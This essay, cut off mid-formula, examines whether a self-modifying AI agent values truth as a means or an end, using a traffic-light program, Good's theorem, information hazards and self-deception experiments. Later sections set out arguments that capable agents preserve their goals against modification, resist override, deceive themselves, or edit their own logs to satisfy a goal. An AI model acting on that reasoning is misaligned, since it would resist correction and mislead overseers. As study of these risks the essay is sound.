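# Truth as a means or an end for an agent that can change its own goals

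## What does it mean to value truth as a means or as an end?

An agent is anything that chooses its actions based on its goals and beliefs. Human agents can change their goals and habits of thought only slowly and in part. A computer program that acts as an agent could in principle change them directly, by rewriting the code that ranks outcomes or the code that turns evidence into beliefs. Philosophers have long debated whether truth is worth having because it is useful or for its own sake, and this debate matters for the design of such programs. A program that values truth only because it is useful might edit its beliefs when an error looks more useful, while one that values truth for its own sake might give up other things to get more of it.

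Suppose a program runs a city's traffic lights and has one goal, fewer accidents. It has written a faster version of itself, but it does not know whether that version has the same goal. Because of a mistake in the rewrite, the new version may instead aim to keep cars moving, which often but not always goes together with few accidents. The program can install the new version, keep its present code, or spend time examining the new code first.

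Fewer accidents is the program's *terminal goal*, something an agent wants for its own sake. Running faster is an *instrumental goal*, something an agent wants only because it helps achieve another goal. The *goal system* is the part of an agent that holds its goals and ranks outcomes by them. The *world model* is the agent's beliefs about the world, including itself, which it uses to predict the results of its actions. Installing the rewrite would be *self-modification*, which is any change an agent makes to its own program, beliefs or goals. Tonight the program's world model is missing information about a goal system.

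### Where beliefs and goals enter a decision

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote on self-improving AI at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a compact account of the difference between means and ends in his essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. His ideal decision-maker has four parts: a list of possible outcomes, a list of possible actions, a utility function U that gives each outcome a number, and a conditional probability function P that gives the probability of each outcome if the agent takes a certain action. The agent works out the expected utility of every action and picks the action with the highest:

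EU(a) = sum over outcomes o of P(o given a) × U(o)

Yudkowsky's example is a man whose sister has pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death has utility 0. He believes that she will live with probability 0.9 if he gives her penicillin and 0.3 if he does not. These probabilities are also the expected utilities of the two choices, so he gives her the drug.

Terminal goals enter this calculation through U and beliefs through P, but instrumental goals do not appear in it. They arise only when the agent models how an action leads to its outcome and notices that some intermediate state regularly leads to something it wants. Their value therefore depends on the agent's factual beliefs. If the brother came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would stop wanting to give it to his sister, but he would want her to live as much as before.

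The traffic program's choice has the same form. Suppose, for illustration, that a faster version with the old goal has utility 1, the present version carrying on has 0.7, and a faster version with a different goal has 0. If the program believes with probability 0.8 that the goal survived the rewriting, installing the new version has an expected utility of 0.8, which is better than keeping the old code. If it believes this with probability 0.6, installing has an expected utility of only 0.6, and keeping the old code is better. The change in belief reverses the program's action even though its goal stays the same. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), an early book-length study of how to design the goals of an AI, makes the same point with the example of a mind that desires a wet sponge and sets the sponge on fire because it believes that fire makes sponges wet.

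That study also calculates the value of a means from the value of its goal. An event with an 83 percent chance of leading to a goal worth 14.81 is worth 12.29. When the goal's value falls to 10.06, the event's value falls to 8.35. Yudkowsky treats instrumental goals as stored shortcuts between decisions and terminal goals. An agent with enough computing power wouldn't need these shortcuts, because it could directly predict how each action would affect its terminal goals.

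An agent can persistently pursue accurate beliefs without valuing them as an end. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes people who mistakenly imagine that a being whose only goal was to spread its genes would starve unless it also valued eating for its own sake, though nobody needs a terminal value for opening car doors in order to get into a car. But an instrumental value is a shortcut, and the agent has no reason to follow it when the means stops serving the end. A person who wants to drive to the shop for chocolate wants to get into the car, but will not rip the door off with a steam shovel to do so. Likewise, if an agent values truth only as a means, it has no reason to want an accurate belief that would do it more harm than good.

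### Accurate beliefs and achieved goals

In *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?*, Yudkowsky gives the two sides of the decision rule their usual names. *Epistemic rationality* is systematically improving the accuracy of one's beliefs, and *instrumental rationality* is systematically achieving one's values. He compares beliefs to a map and the world to the territory. Someone whose map shows a bookcase where there is none will walk over for a book and be disappointed. Accuracy in this sense does not require certainty, so the traffic program's 0.8 can be a good estimate.

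Probability theory is the standard for rational belief, and its rules don't depend on a person's goals. Someone who rates "Bill plays jazz" as less likely than "Bill is an accountant who plays jazz" has made an error whatever their goals, because every accountant who plays jazz is also a person who plays jazz. Decision theory is the standard for rational action, and it applies to any set of goals, good or bad.

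How instrumentally rational an agent with false beliefs can be depends on the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* entry describes adopting suitable means to one's ends, and treats whether an agent's attitudes and actions cohere with one another as a separate question. The mind that burns the sponge passes the test of coherence, but it fails Yudkowsky's test of systematically achieving one's values because its belief is false. His definition favors accurate beliefs only to the extent that they in fact help an agent achieve its values, and it allows for a case in which a false belief would help more.

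No real agent can carry out these calculations in full, because they take far too much computation for most problems. An agent with limited time has to choose which questions to work on, and its reason for wanting truth affects that choice.

### Curiosity, practical use and duty

In *Why Truth?*, Yudkowsky distinguishes three motives for seeking truth, which lead people to prioritize questions differently. A curious person ranks questions by their appeal, and may choose a hard puzzle with a high risk of failure over an easy one because it is more fun. Someone who seeks truth for practical use ranks questions by the expected utility of their answers, which depends on how far the answers could influence a choice, how much the choice matters, and how likely the inquiry is to change the choice from its default. Someone moved by duty ranks questions by an ideal of which truths are most important,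 or of when the obligation to look is strongest. Yudkowsky also counts as duty the view that truth-seeking is useful to society and therefore binding on everyone. A person moved by duty is more likely than a merely curious one to demand that other people seek truth too.

In the traffic case, the program could rank questions differently depending on whether it valued truth out of curiosity, for practical use or as a duty. Suppose the new code runs faster for a reason the program cannot explain, and the explanation has no bearing on whether the goal survived the rewrite. Out of curiosity, the program might first ask why the code is faster. If it valued truth for practical use, it would put that question near the bottom and the question about the goal at the top, since a bad answer about the goal would lead it to keep the old code instead of installing the new. If it valued truth as a duty,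 it could also put the goal question first, on the ground that an agent ought to know what it is aiming at, and it would do so even if it had no rewrite to install and no decision to make.

Yudkowsky grants that seeking truth for its usefulness may seem impure, but he defends it because it provides an outside check. An airplane built on a bad theory of flight crashes, and a shopper with a false belief about the grocery comes home without chocolate milk. Failures like these show which ways of thinking work. A curious person, he argues, may lose interest once the mystery is gone, even if the answer still needs checking, and tales of gods and heroes told around a campfire satisfied curiosity just as well as science did. He is suspicious of duty for a related reason. People can learn mistaken ways of thinking as duties, and when they reach a wrong answer they protest that they thought properly.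 His example is Mr. Spock of *Star Trek*, who gives the chance of survival as 2.234 percent in situations that the ship nearly always survives. Yudkowsky still leaves some room for duty, because anyone who tries to overcome a bias has to begin with a deliberate rule against thinking that way, and such a rule looks much like a duty.

The argument from the outside check is sound only for an agent that acts on its belief, sees the result, and can still correct itself. A shopper who finds no milk can go to another shop. But if the traffic program installs a rewrite with the wrong goal, accidents may rise, and the new version that sees them rise will no longer be trying to prevent them. The program therefore has to be right about the rewrite's goal before installing it.

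### An agent that can edit its own beliefs

Self-modification brings a further difficulty because the process that forms an agent's beliefs is part of its program. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formally model an agent whose every action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other selects either the agent's next utility function or its next policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. In this model, the agent cannot modify its beliefs. They also assume that the probability of its next observation does not depend on its past changes to itself, which they describe as mainly a technical assumption, reasonable if the agent's internals keep some integrity. The model can represent the effect of a changed belief on later behavior as a change of policy, but it cannot represent an agent that no longer has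 undistorted beliefs with which to judge its next change.

Suppose the traffic program believes that a rewrite has a 0.6 chance of keeping its goal, and that it could edit itself to be certain that every rewrite keeps the goal. This edit would be *self-deception*, which means an agent causing itself to hold a belief that its evidence does not support. After the edit, the program would calculate that installing the rewrite has an expected utility of 1, and would install it. By the program's present beliefs, making the edit and then installing is worth 0.6, while leaving its beliefs alone is worth 0.7. A program that judges the edit by its present beliefs will therefore refuse it, but one that scores each option by the beliefs it would hold afterward will accept. Everitt and colleagues prove a similar result about goals, showing that an agent gains by switching to a utility function that rates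 every outcome as perfect if it judges the future by whatever utility function it will have by then.

It also matters what the utility function is about. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky argues that a mother who helps her son can want him to be well, rather than only wanting to believe that he is. She has to imagine him alive to choose an action that saves him, but that doesn't make the imagining her goal. Similarly, if the program's goal concerns accidents on the road, a false belief that there are none achieves nothing by itself, whereas editing its accident log would fully achieve a goal about the number stored there.

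A *seed AI* is an AI designed to start at a modest level and repeatedly improve its own design. In the mailing-list message *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) said he had invented the term and described a program that understands its own source code, rewrites that code and its architecture, and uses the intelligence it has gained to do so again.

An agent that can change its own goals can accumulate errors about itself. *Creating Friendly AI* advises designers to assume that the AI understands its goal system and can alter it at will, and that a change to the goals survives repeated self-improvement only if the AI's beliefs about its goals reflect the change. If so, the AI builds each new version from what it believes its goals are, and a false belief about a goal can become a different goal when the AI next rewrites itself. Yudkowsky also rules out safety measures that depend on the AI believing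 something false, because he expects them to work for a while and then fail completely.

### Three candidate answers

Philosophers ask a version of the same question about people. It seems wrong to form a belief by wishful thinking and right to form it by weighing the evidence. Gélineau's *The true, the good and the justified* examines how much the value of truth can explain this difference. For an agent that can modify itself, we need to explain a *commitment to truth*, meaning a lasting disposition to form accurate beliefs and correct inaccurate ones. There are three possible accounts of what that commitment should be based on.

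On one view, truth is a means. The agent's utility function measures something else, such as fewer accidents, and the agent seeks accurate beliefs because they improve its choices. This view has much in its favor, since under standard assumptions free information never lowers the expected utility of an ideal agent. The view also applies to truths about the agent itself. An agent that tries to pass its goals on to later versions, because this makes them more likely to be achieved, has to know what those goals are. The view is weakest when the assumptions fail and a false belief would serve the goals better.

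On another view, truth is an end. The utility function ranks outcomes at least partly by how accurate the agent's beliefs are, so the agent prefers the future in which it knows more if two futures have the same number of accidents. The extreme case is a *knowledge-seeking agent*, whose only terminal goal is to gain information about its environment. An agent that values truth as an end has a reason to keep an accurate belief even if it is useless. It also has a reason to give up some progress on its other goals to gain knowledge, and its designers have to decide how much.

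Truth may also be neither a means nor an end. One possibility is that it is a rule the agent follows without checking each time whether doing so helps. *Creating Friendly AI* offers a parallel in a traveler who always leaves for the airport thirty minutes early, even on days when the extra time seems wasted, because a traveler cannot foresee every cause of delay and missing a flight is far worse than losing half an hour. Yudkowsky adds that such heuristics may still be instrumental goals, valuable only for the terminal goals they serve. In that case, the rule is a means whose usefulness the agent has stopped recalculating. The other possibility is that truth is part of what belief is. On this account, a state that an agent adopts because it is pleasant or useful, regardless of the evidence, is not a belief. Accuracy is then part of having a world model and does not need to be a separate goal.

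## When do true beliefs serve an agent's goals, and when do false ones?

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free information never lowers an ideal agent's expected utility. This proof is the main support for valuing truth as a means. It rests on several conditions, and most known cases in which an agent gains from ignorance or error violate one of them.

### Good's theorem

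Good was answering a puzzle about probability, whose history Torsell (2024) tells in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Hosiasson, a Polish logician, posed it in 1931 with a playing card lying face down. Someone who knows only that the card came from a full pack gives it a 3/13 chance of being a jack, queen or king. Someone who also sees a mark on its back, and knows that only one in five marked cards is a jack, queen or king, gives it a 1/5 chance. Both have calculated correctly from what they know, so it is not obvious why anyone should prefer to bet using the mark. Good's answer was a proof that an agent can expect to choose better with more evidence. Frank Ramsey had sketched a similar proof in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and Leonard Savage had proved a version in 1954.

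Suppose an agent must choose one of several acts without knowing which of several hypotheses about the world is true. It can choose now, or it can first make a free observation that has several possible results. Let u(i, j) be the utility of act j if hypothesis i is true. Each possible result k then contributes a certain amount to the expected utility of each act:

g(k, j) = sum over hypotheses i of P(hypothesis i) × P(result k given hypothesis i) × u(i, j)

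An agent that chooses now has to settle on one act for every result that it might have seen. The best it can get is

Choosing now = maximum over acts j of [sum over results k of g(k, j)]

An agent that looks first can match its act to the result, and gets

Looking first = sum over results k of [maximum over acts j of g(k, j)]

The *value of information* is how much an agent's expected utility rises if it can learn something before it chooses. It is never negative, because whatever the agent learns, it can still perform the act it would have chosen otherwise, and it will do something else only if that is better. The value is zero only if one act is best whatever the agent learns.

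The traffic program from the previous section now faces higher stakes. It believes with probability 0.7 that its faster version keeps its goals. Installing that version is worth +10 if it keeps the goals and −20 if it doesn't, and declining is worth 0. Installing it without a test therefore has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so a program that can't test the new version should install it. With a perfect test, the program would install the version only if it keeps the goals, for an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. The perfect test is therefore worth 7 − 1 = 6.

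A more realistic test gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, whether or not the goals survived. There are four possible cases:

| New version | Test result | Probability | Install blind | Install only after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the goals | Pass | 0.63 | +10 | +10 |
| Keeps the goals | Fail | 0.07 | +10 | 0 |
| Loses the goals | Pass | 0.03 | −20 | −20 |
| Loses the goals | Fail | 0.27 | −20 | 0 |
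| Expected utility | | | 1 | 5.7 |

The imperfect test raises the value of the choice by 4.7, to 5.7. After a pass, the program's confidence that the goals survived rises from 0.7 to about 0.95. After a fail, it drops to about 0.21, and installing would be worth about −14. A test that was right only 52 percent of the time would be worth nothing, because the program would do best to install the new version whether it passed or failed.

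Good's theorem is about averages, so evidence can still do harm in a particular case. With probability 0.07, the test rejects a good version, and the program misses the 10 it would have gained by installing without testing. The test is still worth having because, with probability 0.27, it prevents a loss of 20. The agent also calculates the average with its own probabilities. If the program's probability of 0.7 is badly wrong, the theorem still explains why the program should want the test, but it doesn't guarantee that the test will help.

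### The conditions of the proof

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, identifies the proof's assumptions. The observation itself does not reduce the agent's payoff. Making it does not change the state of the world or the acts available afterward, so no other agent behaves differently because of what this one has learned. The agent is also certain that it will update its beliefs coherently and then choose the best act. Updating coherently here means conditionalizing. After seeing a result, the agent gives each hypothesis the probability it previously gave that hypothesis on the supposition of that result.

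Skyrms illustrates failures of these conditions with comic examples. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry, and he lights it to make sure that it is, which uses it up. In another example, a prisoner believes that his captor is about to put a worm into his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes, so he has no reason to want an observation. A compulsive loser has no reason to want one either, because he draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then picks the worst act.

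The condition that tests are free is the easiest to drop, because the agent can subtract a test's cost from its value. The traffic program should run the 90 percent test if it costs less than 4.7. If that test costs 1 and the perfect one costs 3, the program should choose the less accurate test, because 5.7 − 1 is more than 7 − 3. An agent that values truth as a means will therefore leave many questions unanswered and many small errors uncorrected. But cost only gives it a reason to stop looking for evidence, not to adopt a belief that its evidence contradicts.

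Coherent updating matters more for an agent that can rewrite itself. If a rewrite damages the code that turns evidence into beliefs, the agent is in the same position as the prisoner with the worm, and information that would have helped it before may now mislead it. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the proof to an agent whose observations make a claim more or less probable without making it certain.

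Skyrms generalizes the result further. In his version, the agent only has to regard the coming change in its beliefs as genuine learning, which means that its present probability for a claim, conditional on later giving the claim probability p, is also p. Deliberate self-deception, such as the traffic program's edit to make itself certain about the rewrite, fails this requirement. The program knows that it will end up with a probability of 1, but its present probability conditional on that is still 0.7, because the edit will happen whether or not the goals survived. The edit is therefore not information in the sense of Good's theorem, so the theorem gives the program no reason to make it.

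The theorem also depends on how the agent evaluates its acts. Good worked within Savage's theory, in which the probability of a state of the world does not depend on the act. Skyrms shows that the theorem fails in *evidential decision theory*, which values an act by the outcome the agent can expect given that it performs the act, even if the act does not cause that outcome. His example is a variant of Newcomb's problem. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. An experimenter has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

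Suppose her predictions are right with probability 0.6, whichever choice the agent makes. An evidential agent expects $600,000 if it takes one box and $401,000 if it takes both, so it takes one. Now suppose she offers to let the agent look inside the opaque box before choosing, and tells it that her predictions are just as accurate for people who look. The agent knows that if it looks, it will take both boxes, because doing so will get it $1,000 more whatever it sees. Since taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty, the agent expects only $401,000 if it looks, so it refuses the information even though it is free. An agent that considers only what its act will cause takes both boxes whether or not it looks, so it loses nothing by looking.

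### Beliefs that affect their own truth

A false belief can serve an agent's goals better than a true one when the belief affects whether it comes true. A commenter in the online discussion *If epistemic and instrumental rationality strongly conflict* describes an agent whose real chance of success is 0.75X when it believes the chance is X. The agent's belief is accurate only if X is zero, in which case it is sure to fail. If it falsely believes that success is certain, it has a 75 percent chance.

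The commenter then shows how the false belief could lose the agent money. Someone offers the agent a bet that pays $100 if it succeeds and costs it $10,000 if it fails. An agent certain of success would see a guaranteed gain of $100. At the real 75 percent chance of success, the bet has an expected loss of $2,425. The belief was useful for one task, but the agent also uses it for other decisions, where being wrong can do far more harm than the belief did good.

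The commenter suggests that an AI could separate the two uses by running a simulation of itself that believes it is certain to succeed. The simulation would do the task while the AI kept the accurate estimate outside it. The AI would take back control when the task was finished or when something very unexpected happened, such as the bet. This would take twice the memory and time. The commenter thinks the main difficulty would be distinguishing the ordinary surprises of the task from events that call for the true estimate.

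If confidence helps only by changing how an agent acts, an agent that can rewrite its own policy could adopt the behavior of a confident agent, such as persisting after a setback, without changing its estimate of its chances. *Don't Believe Wrong Things* argues that, for people too, acting as if something were true is very different from making oneself believe it. The essay gives the example of a friend who is secretly an atheist and lives in an Orthodox Jewish community in Brooklyn, where the rent is low. The friend keeps up the practices that bring the benefit without adopting the belief, though the essay grants that this double life is not ideal.

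### When other agents react to what one knows

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom collects many cases in which knowledge does harm. He defines an *information hazard* as a risk arising from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He leaves out harm from false information and does not try to estimate how common the hazards are or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. His cases can therefore show that there are exceptions to the usual preference for knowledge, but not that they are frequent.

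In several of Bostrom's cases, an agent is worse off because others know what it knows. Two drivers playing chicken speed toward each other, and the one who swerves first loses. A driver who puts on a blindfold can no longer tell when to swerve, so a rational opponent gives way. Similarly, a blackmailer's threat to reveal a secret has no effect on a victim who never learns of the threat. Bostrom calls this danger a *commitment hazard*, meaning that learning something may make an agent less able to commit credibly to a course of action.

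The blindfold helps only because the opponent can see it. If the driver could secretly look through a hole in the cloth, the opponent would still yield, and the driver could still save himself if the opponent turned out to be reckless. Good's theorem would apply to the secret look, because no one else's behavior would depend on it. A program whose code others can inspect may be unable to keep its knowledge secret, so it might gain by deleting a piece of information or never collecting it. Even then it would need only ignorance, like that of the blindfolded driver, who is uncertain where the other car is but believes nothing false about it.

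Information that everyone shares can also hurt everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If they play repeatedly and don't know when the game will end, each may cooperate to keep the other cooperating. If they learn which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, since that can't lead to cooperation in the last round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

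A group may do better when its members see less of what the others do. Bostrom imagines hundreds of people driving to a rock festival who reach a junction where vandals have damaged the signs. Each driver remembers the way correctly with probability 2/3. If the first two cars both turn right, the third driver follows them even if his own memory favors left, and so does everyone behind him. With probability 1/9, the first two drivers are both wrong and everyone gets lost. In thick fog, the drivers couldn't see which way the others turned, so they would have to rely on their own memories. About two thirds would arrive, the festival would start, and the rest could follow the music. Good's theorem is about a single agent and does not imply that a group will do better if each member has more information.

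Knowledge can also endanger its owner more directly. After Stalin's second wife died in 1932, apparently by suicide, officials attributed her death to appendicitis, and the people who knew the real cause were in grave danger. Bostrom reports that two doctors who had refused to sign the false death certificate were later sentenced to death in an allegedly unrelated trial. An agent may also create dangerous information by looking for it. A country that develops a new weapon produces plans that an enemy can steal, and the enemy may later use the weapon against it. An agent facing such a risk has a reason not to investigate a question, even if the answer would be useful and easy to find.

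Other hazards come from how a mind responds to information. In one experiment that Bostrom describes, people watched a wheel of fortune spin before estimating the number of countries in Africa, and those who saw a higher number tended to give a higher estimate. Learning a true but irrelevant fact made their judgment worse. Flickering lights give some people epileptic seizures. Bostrom calls effects that depend on the particular structure of the human brain *neuropsychological hazards*, and notes that a more idealized mind would not have them. A program could still have similar problems, since he has a separate category for computer systems that go wrong because of their input.

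Information may also be bad for an agent that cares about its own state of mind. Suppose a dying mother's only son has been killed in a distant war. She will die in peace if the letter with the news is delayed, but spend her last days in despair if it arrives quickly. Learning the truth would itself destroy her peace of mind, which breaks a condition of Good's theorem. Bostrom does not conclude that ignorance is better for her overall, because on some theories of well-being, a person's life is worse if she doesn't know important facts about what matters most to her. This problem does not arise for the traffic program, because its goal concerns the road and not its own beliefs.

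### Self-deception as a way of deceiving others

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves to deceive others more effectively. Someone who knowingly exaggerates may give himself away by his voice or a nervous movement. If he believes the exaggeration, he has nothing to hide. On this theory, natural selection has favored false beliefs that make a good impression, because other people can partly read a person's beliefs.

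Outside the laboratory, Lamba and Nityananda (2014) found in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others* that observers overrated overconfident people and underrated underconfident ones. Trivers's theory predicts this, but the correlation does not show that confidence causes the favorable judgment. Charming people, for example, might be more confident but get higher ratings because of their charm.

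Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested both steps of the theory experimentally. In the main experiment, 288 people took an intelligence test, and a computer compared each person's score with those of three others chosen at random. The experimenters then told half of the participants that they could later earn €15 by convincing interviewers that they had done well. Before any interview, every participant privately estimated the probability that they had scored in the top two of their group of four. The payment scheme rewarded honest estimates, so participants had no financial reason to overstate their confidence.

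People who expected to do the persuading gave an average estimate of 62.0 percent, and the others 57.8 percent. The difference was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out one person in the comparison group who had estimated 5 percent. A second experiment with 400 people gave firmer support, with averages of 60.8 and 54.4 percent. Since half of each group of four must be in the top two, the average estimate should have been about 50 percent. People were therefore somewhat overconfident on average even with nobody to persuade, and more so when they expected to persuade someone.

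To find out whether confidence helps, the researchers varied it at random. Before the interview, each interviewee saw a ball that the computer had drawn from a virtual urn. The urn held 15 black balls and 5 red ones for those in the top two, and 5 black and 15 red for the rest, so a black ball was good news. But a quarter of the people saw a ball of the misleading color. Two people with the same result could therefore go into the interview with different levels of confidence purely by chance.

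In the interview, each interviewee spoke a single sentence giving their probability of having been in the top two, and was free to exaggerate. Each additional percentage point of private confidence raised the interviewers' estimate by about 0.32 points, or 0.29 when the researchers controlled for the stated probability. The interviewers therefore seem to have picked up something in the speaker's manner beyond the stated number, as Trivers's theory requires.

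Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people were more likely to overestimate their performance if they expected to persuade others, and that the added confidence made them more persuasive. Participants could also gather information about how well they had done, and they searched in a way that was likely to bring them good news. Good's ideal agent, by contrast, wants the most informative evidence whether or not it is pleasant.

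The two experiments show that people adjust their private beliefs when persuasion is rewarded, and that these beliefs help them persuade, but neither can show that natural selection produced self-deception. The setting also favored finding a benefit, because participants made no later decision in which overconfidence could cost them money. Someone who talks his way into a job and then overestimates his ability to do it may be harmed by that belief every day.

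Deceiving itself to appear confident to others would help a self-modifying program only when they can see what it believes but not how it came to believe it. If nobody can read its beliefs, it can claim false confidence while keeping an accurate estimate, without deceiving itself. If others can read its entire program and the record of its edits, they will see that it created the confidence on purpose and will have no reason to trust that confidence. People are often in the intermediate position with one another, because a face can reveal confidence without revealing its source.

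### Soares's *Dark Arts of Rationality*

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares recommends some forms of self-deception. His essay *Dark Arts of Rationality* defends three techniques: changing one's terminal goals, keeping false beliefs in separate compartments of the mind, and convincing one's intuitions of something one consciously rejects. He argues that no strategy is best everywhere. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, cooperating with a player that always defects is the best policy if all the other players cooperate only with those who cooperate with that defector, though it would otherwise seem senseless. Soares thinks human life is a similarly strange environment, because people do not directly control their own motivation.

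Soares begins with an imaginary agent that is perfectly consistent and has several separate terminal goals. Omega, a being with godlike powers, offers to achieve one of them, A, without any work from the agent. In return, the agent must replace A with a new goal, B. Omega guarantees that B does not conflict with the agent's other goals and will take less time and fewer resources than A would have. The agent wants A achieved and does not care how it happens or what comes afterward. If A would have taken ten days of work and B will take six, the agent gets A and has four extra days for its remaining goals. He concludes that the agent should accept.

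Soares's human example is a young woman who wants to be a rock star in an imaginary world where success depends only on merit, so she has to make good music. While she regards music only as a means, she schedules hours of sitar practice, cuts corners when her willpower fails, and writes shallow songs. If she came to love making music for its own sake, she would play in every spare hour and write much better songs. Her wish to be a star therefore gives her a reason to want music as an end. Soares uses "terminal goal" to mean an activity that feels worthwhile in itself, not a final value in a consistent utility function.

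She might even make her best music if she no longer wants to be a rock star. She would then have to give up her goal to have the best chance of achieving it. Soares's answer is to compartmentalize. She can treat music as the end in one part of her mind and remember in another that it is a means, without ever bringing the two together. He thinks people can do this because they are good at being inconsistent.

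Soares uses the same method for false beliefs. He thinks it fairly likely that he could eventually understand any idea another human has had. When he faces a difficult technical problem, he enters a compartment in which he is certain of this, because certainty helps him cope with feeling out of his depth. In another compartment, he believes that his willpower never runs out. He knows this is false, but the belief stops him from mistaking an urge to quit for real exhaustion. He also suggests telling oneself that drinking water improves alertness, because he says placebos work even on people who know they are placebos. He advises readers to check these beliefs regularly against what they really think, and to keep them from spreading outside their compartments.

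In the most extreme technique, Soares convinced his intuitions, without compartmentalizing the belief, that dangerous AI would arrive within about fifteen years. His considered estimate was decades, with wide uncertainty. He did this to make himself specialize. Suppose the best division of the world's research effort gives 30 percent to one problem, 25 percent to the next, and smaller shares to eight others. It is more efficient for 30 percent of researchers to work on the largest problem full time than for every researcher to spend 30 percent of their time on it. But a researcher who takes on that problem may be distracted by the thought that others matter nearly as much. A false sense of urgency kept Soares working on his. He warned that the technique could cause guilt, stress and inner conflict, and did not generally recommend it.

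He later disowned the essay. In a note now at the top, he writes that he lacked the skill to take the good in these techniques and discard the bad, and that a person can get all the same benefits without making their beliefs less accurate. He does not explain how, and he does not refute each example, so the examples still have to be judged separately.

### Which cases remain for an agent that can edit its motivation

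The case for accepting Omega's offer does not depend on human psychology, because even an agent with complete control of its motivation would get everything it now wants while giving up less. This unusual trade gives the agent a reason to change a goal, but it involves no false belief. The agent needs accurate beliefs about Omega's guarantees to know that the trade is a good one.

An agent that could edit its own motivation would not have the musician's problem. She practices badly because knowing that practice is the best way to reach her goal does not make her want to practice. The agent would put as much effort into practice as its contribution to the goal warranted. If the musician learns to love music for its own sake, she also risks continuing to play the sitar after finding a quicker route to stardom. The agent would switch, because it would still treat music as a means.

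An agent with direct control would not need Soares's compartments either. Soares needs to believe that his willpower never runs out because he cannot otherwise ignore a false feeling of exhaustion, but the agent could change the threshold at which it stops work. It could also give all its time to one research problem while correctly believing that the problem deserves 30 percent of the world's effort. Soares says that specialization would not be difficult if he controlled his own motivation. His placebo would work on a program only if some process in the program responded to the belief about water, and the program could then adjust that process directly.

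This argument requires the agent to understand its own code, not just to be able to rewrite it. A program might be able to change any line of its source without understanding which parts determine how hard it works on a problem. If it discovered by trial and error that an inflated estimate of success improved its results, it might keep the estimate for the same reason as Soares. The traffic program could be in this position early in its development, before it understood its own design well enough to find a safer way to get the same improvement.

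Even full control would not help if some outside agent rewarded the false belief itself. In the discussion about conflicts between accuracy and success, another commenter imagines that Omega will destroy everything a person values unless that person actually stops believing in red pandas, rather than just pretending to. One participant gave herself perhaps a 5 percent chance of managing it. She would tell herself that the animals in the videos looked mechanical and that she had never seen a real one, and then grow suspicious of anyone who tried hard to correct her. A program could delete the belief more easily, but it would also have to distort its beliefs about videos, zoos and honest witnesses, or it would soon work out from them that red pandas exist.

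## Would an agent that can change its goals keep them?

An agent that values truth as a means has a reason to learn what its own goals are, because it has to know them to pass them on intact. It loses that reason if it doesn't care whether it keeps them. An agent engages in *goal preservation* when it acts so that its later versions have the same terminal goals. Several writers on AI expect this from almost any capable agent, but their argument relies on assumptions about how the agent judges the future and how well it predicts its own behavior.

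### The argument for goal preservation

The best-known statement of the argument is in *The Basic AI Drives*, by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008). He uses "drive" to mean a tendency that an AI will have unless something explicitly counteracts it. He expects goal-seeking systems to model their own operation, improve themselves, and restate their goals as utility functions. He argues that almost all such systems will protect their utility functions from modification, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions work toward it too.

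Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, describe how the agent would compare goals. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips considers wanting thumbtacks instead. Because it has not switched yet, it judges each goal by how many paperclips that goal would lead to, so it will probably keep the old one.

Bostrom made goal preservation part of a broader thesis, *instrumental convergence*. Some things are useful for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so he expects many intelligent agents to pursue them. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on why an AI might resist human override, lists his examples: self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, technological perfection, resource acquisition, and "goal-content integrity," his name for goal preservation. Bostrom also holds that more or less any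 level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If both claims are right, an AI that wants only paperclips will keep that goal as it becomes more intelligent and will get better at protecting it.

Bostrom's thesis is about what usually helps an agent achieve its goals, so it needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, as Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. On a simple probabilistic account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. Keeping a goal normally does this, but if a rival factory would make the same paperclips anyway, an AI's continued interest in them doesn't make them more likely to be made.

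A familiar thought experiment applies the argument to a person. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi expects that he would kill if he took it, and he doesn't want people to die, so he refuses. He might be content with the killings after taking the pill, but he judges them by the values he has when he makes the choice. He also has to know what the pill does. If he thought it was aspirin, he might take it for a headache, even with the same values.

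Gandhi is a persuasive example partly because he has reasons to refuse besides his goal. He believes that killing is wrong, and becoming a killer might make his own life worse. An AI might have neither moral beliefs nor well-being. The argument for goal preservation is supposed to apply to such an AI too, so it has to rely on the goal alone.

### Three ways to value the future

Everitt and colleagues tested Omohundro's argument in their formal model, in which each of the agent's actions also selects its next utility function or its next policy. They found that the argument works for some ways of calculating expected utility and fails for others. An agent can score a future event by the utility function it has now or by the one it will have when the event happens. It can also predict its future actions from its present policy or from the policy it will have by then. Three combinations matter:

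Hedonistic value = expected sum over steps n of γⁿ × (utility by the function the agent will have then), with the present policy choosing the actions

Ignorant value = expected sum over steps n of γⁿ × (utility by the present function), with the present policy choosing the actions

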